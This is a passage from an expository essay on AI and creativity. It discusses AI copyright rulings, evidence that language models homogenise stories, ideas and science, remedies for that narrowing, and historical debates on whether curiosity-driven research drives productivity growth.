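American copyright law also requires a human author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, the computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture with his AI system as its only author. A federal appeals court ruled against him on that ground in March 2025, and the ruling stands because the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026. People can still own work they made with AI's help under the ruling. The US Copyright Office says that writing a prompt is not normally enough, but that a person can own the parts they wrote, changed or creatively arranged. The law requires only that the author did not copy the work and put in at least a little creativity, so the work does not have to be new in history. The law does not protect style, so an imitation that copies no wording may be legal to sell. Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that training is a separate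 matter, and that copying an author's books to build a model that imitates them should not count as fair use.

### Whether AI has a style of its own

None of these studies identified a style or form that critics credit to AI, but none was designed to find one. Most tested how well a machine could do something people already do. AI prose from a plain prompt does have a recognisable manner, since detectors can identify it easily, but trained readers treat that manner as a fault.

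Some AI images have looked less like anything people had made before. In 2015 Google engineers took a network trained to recognise objects and had it repeatedly alter a picture to strengthen whatever it faintly detected. Clouds and trees filled with eyes and dogs' faces, partly because the training pictures had included so many dogs. The engineers called the technique "Inceptionism", and a San Francisco gallery exhibited the results the following year. The look came from what the network had learned, not from anyone's design, but people decided that it was worth exhibiting.

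Other researchers have tried to make a machine look for new styles. Ismayilzada and colleagues describe a 2017 system with two networks, one that generated pictures and one that classified them. The first was trained to generate pictures that the second would classify as art but could not match to any style it had learned. This is a clever way to reward departures from existing styles, but a picture that fits no known style may be a mess, and even a good one does not become a style until artists want to make more like it.

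## Whether AI narrows the range of ideas

Homogenisation is the tendency of outputs from many users or models to become alike. If a model suggests the same good plot to a thousand writers, each may write a better story than they would have alone, but the stories will be monotonous as a group. Judging poems or pictures one at a time cannot show whether they resemble one another.

In an experiment published in 2024, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser let some people get ideas from a language model before writing a short story, while others wrote without help. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) reports that the help improved individual stories but reduced the variety across them. Because the experimenters controlled who could use the model, this is evidence that the help caused both effects, though only for short stories and a model that is now old.

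### How training makes likely answers likelier

Suppose a model chooses among four story ideas with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The chance that two users receive the same idea is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1², or 0.30. If further training squares each probability and rescales them to add up to 1, the new probabilities are about 0.53, 0.30, 0.13 and 0.03, and the chance of a match rises to about 0.39. The rarest idea has the largest proportional drop, from one user in ten to one in thirty. A second round of squaring would cut that to about one in 350.

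Training towards preferred answers can have exactly this effect. A common method gives the model a reward r for an answer people like and a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour. The best balance between the two gives each answer a probability proportional to p × e^(r/β), where p is the old probability and β is the strength of the penalty. If people like all four ideas equally, r is the same for each and the probabilities don't change. But if people prefer familiar-sounding ideas, r rises with p, and when r = β × ln p, the new probability is proportional to p × p. This sharpening would also explain why the trained models that Yue and colleagues tested did better with one attempt and worse with hundreds.

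The scoring can also rank one answer above others that people like about equally. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended questions, and found that automatic scoring systems agreed with people less on answers that people thought were about equally good. A model trained on such scores may learn to give one answer where people would have been happy with several.

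Nobody has shown how much of the homogenisation comes from this stage of training. Liwei Jiang blamed it in comments to KQED, a Californian public broadcaster, but the paper leaves the cause open and lists the pretraining data as another possibility. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026), researchers generated 20,000 stories with four models and found that 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words, which included characters' names, places and jobs. Yet only about 4% of the stories in the later training data of one model, OLMo 3, contained any of those words, so the models were not simply repeating the most common story they had seen. The researchers suspect that training models to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content pushes them towards a few safe choices, but have not tested this.

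### How alike the answers are

To measure how alike AI models' answers are, Jiang and colleagues had 25 models answer each of 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot users 50 times. They turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated how similar the embeddings were. Answers from a single model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same Chinese family wrote the same motto for a self-help page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

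These similarity scores are hard to interpret without a good comparison. Jiang and colleagues noted that answers to unrelated questions score between 0.1 and 0.2, but any two sensible answers to the same question would score higher than that. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) compared answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Half of these pairs scored above roughly 0.7, and between 20% and 32% scored above 0.8. Pairs in Jiang and colleagues' study passed 0.8 about two to three times as often, so an effect remains, but it is much smaller than the comparison with unrelated questions suggested.

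Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time. Among the answers that settled on a single metaphor, 85% used a river, so two users would both get a river about 72% of the time. But people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and the models may only be reflecting that. The researchers tried to collect human answers online for comparison but gave up because they suspected language models had written most of the submissions.

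*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compares answers from models and humans in 13 languages. The average similarity was 0.750 between answers from two different models and 0.657 between answers from two different people. Models' answers were more alike than people's in every language except Basque. Two answers from the same model were even more alike, at 0.857, which matters because many people consult the same model but hear from many different humans. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) likewise found that stories by ten models resembled one another more than stories written by people on a Reddit forum did.

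The evidence on newer models is mixed. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) reports that over three years of releases, different companies' models became more similar in their answers to the kind of request Jiang and colleagues used, with the average distance between answers falling from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), the gap in variety between people's first ideas and a model's roughly doubled when the researchers switched to GPT-5.6 Sol, a recent reasoning model (one that works through a problem before answering). But Wang and colleagues found that 2026 models given only a research topic proposed slightly more varied ideas than their 2025 predecessors.

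Some homogenisation affects only style. Nature Asia reports that Zhivar Sourati and colleagues had three older models rewrite thousands of human texts. Variation in the complexity of the writing fell by 21% to 50%, but in 87% of cases the meaning hardly changed. Asking a model what to argue is riskier than asking it to polish a finished essay, which may remove some of the writer's own voice but will probably preserve their argument.

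### Whether science is narrowing

The largest study of AI's effect on the range of scientific topics is *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which *Nature* published in 2026. It covers 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025, of which a language model identified 310,957 as having used AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations.

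Hao and colleagues compared the range of topics by placing papers in a space where similar papers lie close together and measuring the diameter of the region that a sample covered. The diameter was 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another, which suggests that researchers were working on the same popular subject without building on each other's results.

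These are correlations. Ambitious scientists in well-funded laboratories might adopt AI sooner and would have published more anyway. The advantage remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, but they acknowledge that they cannot fully establish the cause. The 4.63% is a difference between two groups of papers and does not mean that science as a whole has narrowed by that amount. AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, and most of the period studied came before chatbots, when using AI usually meant training a program to find patterns in data.

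Hao and colleagues found that the availability of data best explained where scientists used AI. Researchers who already worked on subjects with plenty of data may have been more likely to adopt it, which could produce the narrower range even if AI never changed anyone's choice of subject. But if scientists move to those subjects because AI makes them productive there, AI is narrowing science. The study cannot fully separate these explanations.

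AlphaFold seems to have had the opposite effect. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, compared proteins whose structure nobody knew before AlphaFold with proteins whose structure laboratories had already measured. Basic research on the first group grew by 15% to 40% relative to the second. This is better evidence of cause, because a general rise in protein research would have affected both groups. Hill and Stein have not yet seen a similar shift in early drug development. It makes sense that AlphaFold would affect science differently from most AI methods, because it supplied information about neglected proteins, whereas most AI methods need plenty of existing data.

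Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, studied what AI agents propose when they choose the research ideas themselves. They gave agents sets of five related papers and collected 219,655 ideas across 155 research areas. They asked the agents for novel ideas, and in one version of the instructions, for ideas "unlike anything seen before". Within each area, two AI ideas were on average 0.554 apart, 7.5% less than the 0.599 between two human papers. The AI ideas were more concentrated than the human papers in every one of the 12 fields except mathematics.

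The AI ideas also stayed closer to the five starting papers than later human papers citing at least one of them did. About 90% of the AI ideas introduced a method not found in the starting papers, but only 10.5% asked a new research question. This supports Wolf's view that models are better at answering questions than at finding them.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the agents, because a human paper can cite one of the five papers in passing and be about something else. Four of the five models were also fairly small. But the larger one, GPT-5.4, produced the narrowest range of all, even though the human papers near its ideas had about as many citations as the later human work. The experiment shows only how these agents behave under these instructions. Scientists who use them may not end up with narrower research, since they can ignore most of what an agent proposes.

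### How well the remedies work

Changing the request is the easiest remedy. Thennal D K and Hatzel found that telling models what to avoid, or making their word choices more random, did little to make stories more varied. Schaeffer and colleagues had more success with metaphors, for example by asking the model to avoid whatever most language models would write. Among answers that a labelling model could classify, the share using the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, so the rewording mostly spread answers more evenly over ideas the models were already producing.

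Giving each request a different starting point seems to work better. In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, researchers had a model answer as a range of ordinary people. Its first ideas were then slightly more varied than real people's on one measure, equal on another and slightly less varied on a third. Wang and colleagues instead varied the papers a model based its ideas on. Ideas based on the same eight papers were 5.6% to 17.9% less varied than ideas generated without any papers. When they pooled ideas based on different sets of papers, four of the five ways of choosing papers increased variety, by 10.2% to 18.1%. Having a model think in different languages before answering in English also increases variety, according to *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026).

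These results suggest that the standard experiments, which send every model the same short request, overstate how much AI narrows the range of ideas for people who bring their own material. The experiments are probably quite accurate for someone who types "give me a story idea".

Developers can also change the model. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), researchers rewarded a model for varying features such as genre and tone across a group of stories. Its stories became more varied while keeping a basic level of quality. In *CreativityNeuro*, Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026) identified the parameters that mattered more for requests like "Surprise me" than for requests like "Be precise", and strengthened them in six small models. People rated the modified models' suggested uses for everyday objects as more original and surprising but less useful. One highly rated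 suggestion was to turn a book into a giant marimba.

The judge that Artiles and colleagues trained to find coherent but unlikely combinations is another way to look for unusual research directions. They compared it with Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and random choice, each of which selected 300 combinations of three building blocks. The table gives the average human rating for overall quality and the effective number of distinct ideas, which would be 300 if no two combinations shared a block and 1 if all were identical.

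| How the 300 ideas were chosen | Effectively distinct ideas | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, asked 300 separate times | 57 | 4.03 |
| Gemini, asked 300 separate times | 97 | 3.68 |
| Gemini, asked for all 300 at once | 183 | not rated |
| Claude, asked for all 300 at once | 198 | not rated |
| Trained judge | 225 | 4.03 |
| Random choice | 250 | 3.75 |

Most of Claude's lack of variety disappeared when it could see its earlier suggestions. Three hundred scientists who each ask Claude for one idea would not get that benefit, because no conversation includes the others' answers. The trained judge's ideas were more varied still and seemed as good as Claude's, but only ten people rated ten ideas from each source. All of the judge's ideas recombined blocks that the field already had.

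Ideas can become less varied again once the research begins. Artiles and colleagues gave ten ideas from each source to an automated system that refined them, ran experiments and wrote reports. Two of Claude's ten ideas were about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, but eight of the ten final reports were. None of the trained judge's ideas, or the reports developed from them, were about interpretability.

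### Why discovery needs variety

Suppose ten laboratories are trying to solve the same problem with different approaches, each with an independent 10% chance of working. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Now suppose an AI model recommends the same better approach to all of them, with a 20% chance of working. Each laboratory doubles its own chance by following the advice, but if they all follow it, they will succeed or fail together, and the chance that anyone solves the problem falls to 20%.

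Routine work is different because its value usually depends on how well each piece turns out. If ten accountants learn the same better way to check invoices, all ten do better work, and the similarity of their methods does no harm. In discovery, one success can make up for nine failures, since everyone can use the result.

In *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge*, Mabrok (2026) argues that science as a whole can get stuck this way, because improving an existing theory is easier than starting a different one that might eventually be better. In 1894, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed a theory of how wings produce lift. Mathematical physicists at Cambridge dismissed it, partly because Lanchester was an outsider, while a rival school in Göttingen developed similar ideas into workable predictions. This history shows the value of having a second group with different tastes.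 Mabrok's larger claim, that today's science is almost certainly not the best we could have had, is hard to test because nobody knows what the alternative would look like.

Uniformity also has benefits. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that overlapping work helps scientists check and extend results. In *The Variance Paradox*, Ghafouri (2025) argues that AI can make ideas from different fields easier to combine by putting them into a common form, so a loss of variety within fields could lead to new combinations between fields. He expects this only if people select and rework the models' output, and he offers it as a prediction to test.

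The ten laboratories also have little reason to diversify their approaches themselves. If one of them goes back to its own approach while the other nine follow the model, the chance that at least one laboratory succeeds rises from 20% to 28%, but that laboratory's own chance falls from 20% to 10%. A funder who cares only about solving the research problem would want it to switch, and might have to pay it to do so.

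## Whether curiosity drives productivity or follows it

Governments and foundations fund much research that no company would choose, partly because they believe that satisfying scientists' curiosity eventually makes everyone richer. People who hold this belief often conflate three claims: that curious people innovate more than others, that curiosity-driven research raises productivity, and that productivity could not keep growing without curiosity. The third claim is the strongest, and the view that machines must become curious before they can take over innovation depends on something like it.

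Economists usually measure technical progress by total factor productivity, or TFP, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. If a country's labour and capital both grow by 1% and its output grows by 3%, TFP has grown by about 2%. TFP covers everything that labour and capital don't explain, including better management and errors in the data. A discovery shows up in TFP only after many people have put it to use, which can take decades.

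### Flexner's useless knowledge

Abraham Flexner, the first director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, made the best-known case that curiosity comes first. In *The Usefulness of Useless Knowledge* (1939), he recalls asking George Eastman, the founder of Kodak, who was the most useful worker in science. Eastman named Guglielmo Marconi, the radio pioneer. Flexner replied that Marconi was inevitable and had added "merely the last technical detail". James Clerk Maxwell had already worked out the theory of electromagnetic waves in 1865, and Heinrich Hertz had detected the waves in 1887 and 1888. Neither man had given any thought to practical use.

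Flexner thought that most of the great discoveries that turned out to benefit people had started with curiosity. Paul Ehrlich, as a medical student in Strasbourg, neglected his anatomy course and covered his desk with spots of coloured dye. When his professor asked what he was doing, he said he was trying things out. Staining with his dyes later became the standard way for hospitals to examine blood. Flexner admitted that leaving such people alone would waste money, but he thought that all the waste in the history of bacteriology was negligible compared with the benefits.

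Flexner starts from successes and works backwards, which weakens his argument. Almost any modern invention draws on some earlier pure science, but finding that link doesn't show how much other pure science led nowhere, or whether the invention would have arrived anyway. If Marconi's contribution was inevitable, Hertz's may have been too, since Oliver Lodge was detecting electromagnetic waves along wires in England in 1888.

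Maxwell's physics was also less remote from practice than Flexner suggests. Maxwell served on a committee that set a standard unit of electrical resistance, which telegraph engineers badly needed, and he acknowledged in his 1873 treatise that telegraphy had given accurate electrical measurement a commercial value. Flexner's example of probability theory also weakens his argument. He says that the mathematicians who founded it wanted to make gambling rational, but failed and gave insurers their methods instead. The useful result was unforeseen, but the original aim was practical.

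Six years later, Vannevar Bush, who had directed American scientific research during the Second World War, turned a similar view into policy. In *Science The Endless Frontier*, Bush (1945) told the president that "basic research is the pacemaker of technological progress". He warned that a country relying on others for basic science would be slow in industry and weak in trade (quoted in Tufts Now, 2025). Congress created the National Science Foundation in 1950, and governments have used Bush's argument to justify research budgets ever since.

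### From Darwin's flower beds to hybrid maize

Flexner's chain from Maxwell to Marconi stops short of measuring what radio added to productivity. The history of hybrid maize includes such a measurement.

In the 1860s Charles Darwin grew toadflax, a common wild flower, to study inheritance. He raised one bed from self-fertilised seed and another from crossed seed, and was surprised that the crossed plants grew taller and stronger. He spent eleven years testing this in other species because he wanted to know why so many flowers have elaborate ways of getting pollen from another plant. His results, published in 1876, included a small trial with maize in which the crossed plants averaged about 20 inches tall and the self-fertilised ones about 17½.

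William Beal, a botanist at Michigan's agricultural college, knew Darwin's work and began crossing varieties of maize to raise yields, but few farmers adopted the practice. George Shull took the next large step at a research station on Long Island that the Carnegie Institution had set up to study evolution. From about 1905, he grew maize to find out how plants inherit the number of rows of kernels on a cob. He fertilised plants with their own pollen for several generations, and each line became more uniform but smaller and weaker. When he crossed two of these lines, the offspring were vigorous and nearly identical. He reported this in 1908 and 1909, and saw that a breeder could look for the best pair of lines and repeat the cross every year.

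The method was too expensive at first because the feeble plants produced little seed. Donald Jones, at Connecticut's agricultural experiment station, solved this around 1917. He crossed line A with line B and line C with line D, then crossed the two hybrids with each other, so that the seed farmers bought had grown on a strong plant. In the late 1930s, Iowa's farmers increased the share of their maize land planted with hybrids from 10% to 90% in about four years.

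In 1958 the economist Zvi Griliches calculated the return on research into hybrid maize. He assumed that hybrids yielded about 15% more than ordinary maize. He put the accumulated cost of the research up to 1955 at about $131 million, including interest at 10% a year, and the benefits at the equivalent of roughly $900 million a year, a return of nearly 700%. But investors usually state a return as the interest rate at which costs and benefits would balance, and on that measure the same research returned between 35% and 40%. The Federation of American Scientists' *Research Agenda* (2026) says that studies of research spending still produce "wildly different estimates" depending on the method.

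This chain took about 60 years from Darwin's book to the fields of Iowa. It is good evidence that a question with no practical aim can lead to a large, measurable gain, but weaker evidence that the gain depended on the question. Beal and Jones wanted better maize, and Edward East, who also worked on crop improvement, was inbreeding maize in Connecticut at about the same time as Shull, so hybrids might have come anyway, perhaps somewhat later. Griliches also picked one of the most successful innovations in the history of farming, and his costs leave out the botany that led to nothing.

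### Knowing why things work

The economic historian Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics, has a more general account of how knowledge leads to growth. The Nobel Prize's *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025) explains that he distinguishes prescriptive knowledge, such as recipes and drawings for making something work, from propositional knowledge, which describes regularities in nature and so shows why it works. In the nineteenth century, the Hungarian doctor Ignaz Semmelweis discovered that far fewer mothers died after childbirth if doctors washed their hands. He knew that handwashing worked but not why, and he might have persuaded his colleagues sooner if he could have shown them the bacteria.

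Mokyr (2005), in *The Intellectual Origins of Modern Economic Growth*, concedes that most of the first inventions of the Industrial Revolution owed little directly to science. He thinks the harder problem is to explain why invention kept going. Europe had had earlier waves of invention, such as the one Mokyr (2007) describes in *The European Enlightenment*. In the fifteenth century, the printing press, the three-masted ship and iron casting settled into standard designs, and improvement nearly stopped. An economy that grows by 0.2% a year takes about 350 years to double, while one that grows by 1.5% takes about 47.

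Mokyr argues that later inventors increasingly understood what they were working with. Someone who knows why a machine works can repair it and adapt it to a new use, and doesn't waste years on perpetual motion or on turning lead into gold. Without that understanding, he thinks, tinkering would have run into diminishing returns.

His definition of propositional knowledge includes much more than theory. People in the eighteenth century measured and tabulated the properties of materials from iron to molasses long before anyone could explain them. The engineer John Smeaton, for example, tested model water wheels in the 1750s and found that a wheel turned by water falling from above was about twice as efficient as one pushed from below. He had no theory of energy, but a mill owner could use the result at once.

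Mokyr's history shows the value of understanding, but it supports Flexner less than it seems to, because people can seek understanding for practical reasons. Smeaton wanted better mills, and Francis Bacon, whose programme inspired much of this work, wanted people to understand nature for "the relief of man's estate". Mokyr also thinks that understanding was not enough without skilled artisans who could turn a design into a product (Leonardo da Vinci's helicopter remained a drawing), or without a society that let new methods displace old ones.

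### When practice came first

The steam engine is the standard example of technology coming before science. Thomas Newcomen, an ironmonger from Devon, built a working engine in 1712, and James Watt greatly reduced its fuel consumption from the 1760s on. Only in 1824 did the French engineer Sadi Carnot ask how much work any engine could get out of heat. Later physicists turned his answer into a formula. An engine that takes in heat at temperature T₁ and releases it at a lower temperature T₂, both measured from absolute zero, can convert at most

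1 − T₂/T₁

of the heat into work. With a boiler at 100°C (373 K) and a condenser at 40°C (313 K), the limit is 16%, however good the workmanship. Carnot's question came from engines that already existed, and the science of thermodynamics grew out of it. In the 1890s, Rudolf Diesel used that science to design an engine that wasted less heat.

Before the steam engine, a practical problem with pumps led to a scientific explanation. Within 75 years, Newcomen's engine relied on the same principle and was first used to pump water out of mines. Italian pump makers knew that a suction pump could not raise water more than about ten metres, and Galileo wrote about the puzzle in 1638. A few years later, Evangelista Torricelli explained that the weight of the atmosphere pushes the water up and can support only a limited height of it. In Newcomen's engine, steam filled a cylinder, a jet of cold water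 condensed it, and the atmosphere drove the piston down into the partial vacuum. It is uncertain how much of the science Newcomen knew.

In a 1966 book, the American economist Jacob Schmookler compared patents in railways and other industries with investment in those industries. Patents tended to rise or fall after investment did. He reasoned that if inventions had been causing the investment, patents should have moved first. He also studied the histories of nearly a thousand important inventions in farming, papermaking, oil refining and railways. In many cases he found a record of an economic problem or opportunity prompting the inventor's work, but he found no record of a scientific discovery doing so.

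Nathan Rosenberg, an economic historian at Stanford, pointed out that demand helps explain which of the possible inventions people make, but not what is possible. People wanted cures for infections just as badly in 1700 as in 1900, but demand could do very little until someone had discovered bacteria. An inventor may also rely heavily on science without having been prompted by it, and the records Schmookler used would not show that reliance.

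Rosenberg nevertheless thought that technology determines much of what scientists study. Mokyr puts him among those who believed that causation ran mainly from technology to science. Radio, which Flexner traced back to Maxwell, also illustrates Rosenberg's view. In the early 1930s, Bell Telephone Laboratories asked Karl Jansky to find out what was causing the static on transatlantic radio calls. He traced one faint hiss to the Milky Way, and this discovery began radio astronomy. Mokyr responds that science and technology both depended on the belief, which spread during the Enlightenment, that people could improve their lives by learning about nature.

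### Whether wealth pays for curiosity

Terence Kealey, a British biochemist, argues that countries become rich first and do science afterwards, and that governments need not pay for it. In a 1996 book he pointed out that Britain industrialised although its government spent very little on science, while France fell behind even though its government spent more. The United States had become the world's richest large economy before its federal government funded much research outside farming and defence, and its growth did not speed up when federal funding rose sharply after 1945. Kealey also thinks companies have good reason to do some basic research themselves, because they need experts who can understand other people's discoveries. He thinks public funding displaces private funding.

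The comparison of growth before and after 1945 is weak evidence, because nobody knows how fast the American economy would have grown without the research. Economic theory doesn't settle the matter either. Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 prize with Mokyr, built a model in which companies invest in research to take the market from one another. A company earns nothing from its invention once a rival has improved on it, though society still benefits, so companies may do too little research. But a company can make a large profit from a tiny improvement by taking its rival's customers, so companies may do too much. Which effect is larger depends on the market.

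The history of hybrid maize partly fits Kealey's view. Darwin lived on family money, some of which came from the Wedgwood pottery works, and Shull worked for a private foundation endowed by the steel magnate Andrew Carnegie. Industry's productivity paid for their curiosity, which then raised the productivity of farms. Jones, however, worked at a public station. Kealey disagrees with Bush about who should pay, and he could be right about that even if Flexner is right about what curious people achieve.

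### Pasteur and the false choice

Donald Stokes, an American political scientist, thought that both sides had accepted a false choice between understanding and use. In *Completing the Bush Model*, he blames the way people read Bush. By his account, Bush defined basic research by its search for general laws of nature, but readers took him to mean that it must have no practical purpose. Bush encouraged this reading by warning that applied research would drive out pure research if the two were mixed.

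Stokes suggested asking two separate questions about any project: whether it is meant to advance fundamental understanding, and whether it is meant to have a practical use. Niels Bohr studied the atom only to understand it, while Thomas Edison worked on electric lighting only for its use. Louis Pasteur had both aims. He studied fermentation partly to help brewers and winemakers with spoiled batches, and his work helped found microbiology. Carnot belongs in the same category as Pasteur. Flexner himself had described Pasteur as drawing far-reaching theory from practical problems, but he did not change his argument as a result.

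Some research groups pursue discovery and application at once. Peiris (2026), in *Discovery is not the opposite of application*, describes Britain's work on gravitational waves, which public agencies supported for about forty years before the first detection in 2015. To build the detectors, physicists in Glasgow learned to suspend mirrors almost free of vibration. They used the same skill to make a small gravity sensor that now monitors volcanoes. Others used their experience of measuring tiny vibrations to turn stem cells into bone-building cells by shaking them. Peiris, who declares that she has received public funding for curiosity-driven research, concludes that cutting the discovery research would have meant losing the inventions too. That is plausible for these inventions, but it doesn't show what forty years of money spent directly on gravity sensors and bone disease would have produced.

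### Whether curious people innovate more

Psychologists find that people who score high on curiosity also tend to score high on creativity. Nicola Schutte and John Malouff combined ten studies and found a correlation of about 0.4, which means differences in curiosity account for roughly 16% of the differences in creativity. Many such studies ask people to rate themselves, so some of the correlation may reflect how people like to describe themselves.

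In a 2010 study of more than 1,700 scientists and engineers with doctorates working in American companies, Henry Sauermann and Wesley Cohen found that those who cared most about intellectual challenge applied for more patents. So did those who cared most about money, while those who valued job security applied for fewer. These findings support a modest version of the claim that curious people innovate more, but they also show that curiosity is not the only motive associated with invention. Success may also have made some of these people more interested in their work.

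Nobody can assign people to be curious, but funders can give scientists more or less freedom to follow their curiosity. Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso used this in a 2011 study. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private American funder, supports "people, not projects". According to *The troubles with peer review for allocating research funding*, it funds them for seven years or more and explicitly encourages them to take risks. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, mostly awards shorter grants for projects that applicants must describe in advance.

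The three economists identified 73 life scientists whom the institute had chosen between 1993 and 1995 and followed their work through 2006. The Guild of Scientific Troubadours (2009) describes a comparison group that included 393 scientists who had won prizes early in their careers and relied on NIH grants. The economists weighted this group so that its earlier record resembled that of the 73. The institute's scientists then published about 39% more papers than the comparison group, and about 96% more papers that ranked among the most cited 1%. They also published more papers that drew less attention than their own weakest earlier work. One would expect both results from people who had been free to try things that might fail.

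The study has two main weaknesses. The institute may have been good at spotting scientists who were about to do important work, even when their earlier records didn't show it. It also gave them more money, so nobody can say how much of the difference came from patience and how much from the budget. The data also include no measure of the scientists' curiosity, and citations are a poor measure of productivity.

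### Links between patents and papers

In a 2017 study in *Science*, Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones measured how closely inventions depend on science. They linked 4.8 million American patents with 32 million scientific papers. A patent that cites a paper is one step from the paper, a patent that cites that patent is two steps from the paper, and so on.

Of the papers with at least one citation, 80% eventually led to a patent, and 61% of the patents led back to a paper. The usual distance was two to four steps. Mathematics was among the fields furthest from patents, and computer science was among the closest. Papers that a patent cited directly also tended to have more influence within science, which fits Stokes's view that work with a use in mind can be good science.

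These figures show that science and invention are closely connected, but they can make one seem more dependent on the other than it is. If ten later works cite each paper and ten more cite each of those, four steps can reach 10,000 works, so we should expect most papers to reach a patent somewhere. A citation may also record an idea the inventor needed or only one that a lawyer thought relevant. The figures don't show why anyone did the research, since a paper on a new battery material and one on the early universe both count as science. And 39% of patents had no recorded link to a paper, direct or indirect.

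### Public research and productivity

The best evidence on productivity concerns public spending. Governments may spend more on research when the economy is already doing well, so simply comparing research budgets with later growth would be misleading. In *The Returns to Government R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2026) therefore went through all the significant changes in the research budgets of five American agencies since the Second World War, looking for those that were largely unexpected and unrelated to other causes of growth. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, for example, Congress spent far more on space for reasons that had little to do with American productivity. Fieldhouse and Mertens then used data from 1948 to 2021 to trace how total factor productivity changed in the years after such budget changes.

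When civilian research spending rose, productivity rose too, but the effect became clear only between eight and fifteen years later. A spending increase that added 1% to the government's stock of research eventually raised business productivity by about 0.2%. Some of that came indirectly, because states also built more schools, universities and roads after such increases. When Fieldhouse and Mertens removed the estimated effect of this construction, the gain was about 0.11% for all government research and about 0.06% for civilian research alone.

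This small effect implies a very large return because the stock of civilian research is also small, averaging 3.9% of GDP. Adding 1% to it costs about 0.039% of GDP, so if output then rises by 0.06%, each extra dollar returns roughly $1.50 a year. The economists estimate a return of $1.40 to $2.10, and they attribute about a fifth of the growth in business productivity since the war to government-funded research. Private companies also spent slightly more on research after these increases, which is the opposite of what Kealey's argument implies.

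In 2024, Arnaud Dyèvre reached a similar conclusion using data on individual companies and their patents. He estimates that the decline in government research can explain about a third of the slowdown in American productivity growth since the Second World War. Clancy, in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth*, values both studies because they cover federal research as a whole, whereas a study of one programme may have happened to pick an unusually good one.

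Defence research is harder to judge. Fieldhouse and Mertens found little sign that it raised productivity within fifteen years, perhaps because much of it is secret or goes into developing particular weapons. But they also cite a study of several rich countries in which Enrico Moretti and colleagues found that defence research raises private research and productivity.

These estimates do not isolate the return on curiosity-driven research. Most of the extra civilian money went to NASA, and the next largest share went to the NIH. Landing people on the moon was a practical goal with a deadline. Basic research made up only about a fifth of all government research spending over the period, but civilian increases favoured it, so basic research may still account for much of the return.

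Gerard (2026), in *Matt Clancy on Science and the Returns to R&D*, reports that basic research has its greatest economic effect after about 20 years. If so, a study that stops at fifteen years will miss some of the benefit from the research that Flexner cared about. Tania Babina and colleagues looked at research closer to this kind, funded by federal grants to universities. They found that cuts to these grants led to fewer publications and fewer new high-technology companies, but they did not measure productivity across the economy.

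Official labels don't always help to identify curiosity-driven research either. Britain's main research funder says that more than half its budget supports such research. But Peiris calculates that only 8.8% goes to projects that scientists propose themselves and other scientists review, once she leaves out buildings, subscriptions and general grants to universities.

Peiris cites estimates that British public research returns about ten times the investment and American research about five times. She also argues that a few rare discoveries account for most of the benefit, so broad cuts risk losing the next one. This second point weakens the first, because if one project in ten thousand produces most of the return, an average over a few decades depends heavily on whether that period included such a project. The average is then an unreliable guide to the next few decades.

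### Whether productivity could grow without curiosity

Productivity can rise for a while without any research. The Horndal steelworks in Sweden made no significant new investment for 15 years, yet its output per hour rose nearly 2% a year, or about a third in all, apparently because its workers got better at their jobs. Flexner himself tells how the water supply failed one day at a French factory that made artificial silk. The workers found that the thread spun much better without water, and the accident gave the industry an important new process. They had to notice the improvement, but they didn't need to be curious about the nature of cellulose to do so.

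A more careful version of the claim is that such gains run out. This is close to Mokyr's view, and the fifteenth century is a reasonable example. But there are only a handful of such episodes in history, and they differed in many other ways. What they seem to have lacked is an understanding of why things worked, which people can seek for commercial reasons as well as out of curiosity. Bell Telephone Laboratories, for example, paid Jansky to understand static because it was bad for business.

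The economist Edmund Phelps comes closest to defending the claim itself. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Lauri Pietinalho, Jukka Luoma and Matt Statler use his work to argue that no analysis of existing knowledge can lead to something really new, so an innovative economy depends on people who want to explore and create. But some of Phelps's innovators want to make a difference, some want to give something to their community, and some want to see whether their ideas are right. Only the last of these motives is much like curiosity. The argument is also theoretical and does not compare economies.

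It may be impossible to compare growth with and without curiosity, because every economy that has grown has had curious people in it. Curious people also lived through centuries of stagnation, so curiosity was clearly not sufficient for growth. Historians can show that somebody had to find out why engines, crops and diseases behave as they do, but not that those people had to want the answer for its own sake. A wage, a prize or the kind of reward that computer scientists build into artificial curiosity might have motivated them just as well.

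## What creativity has to do with superintelligence

### Good's last invention

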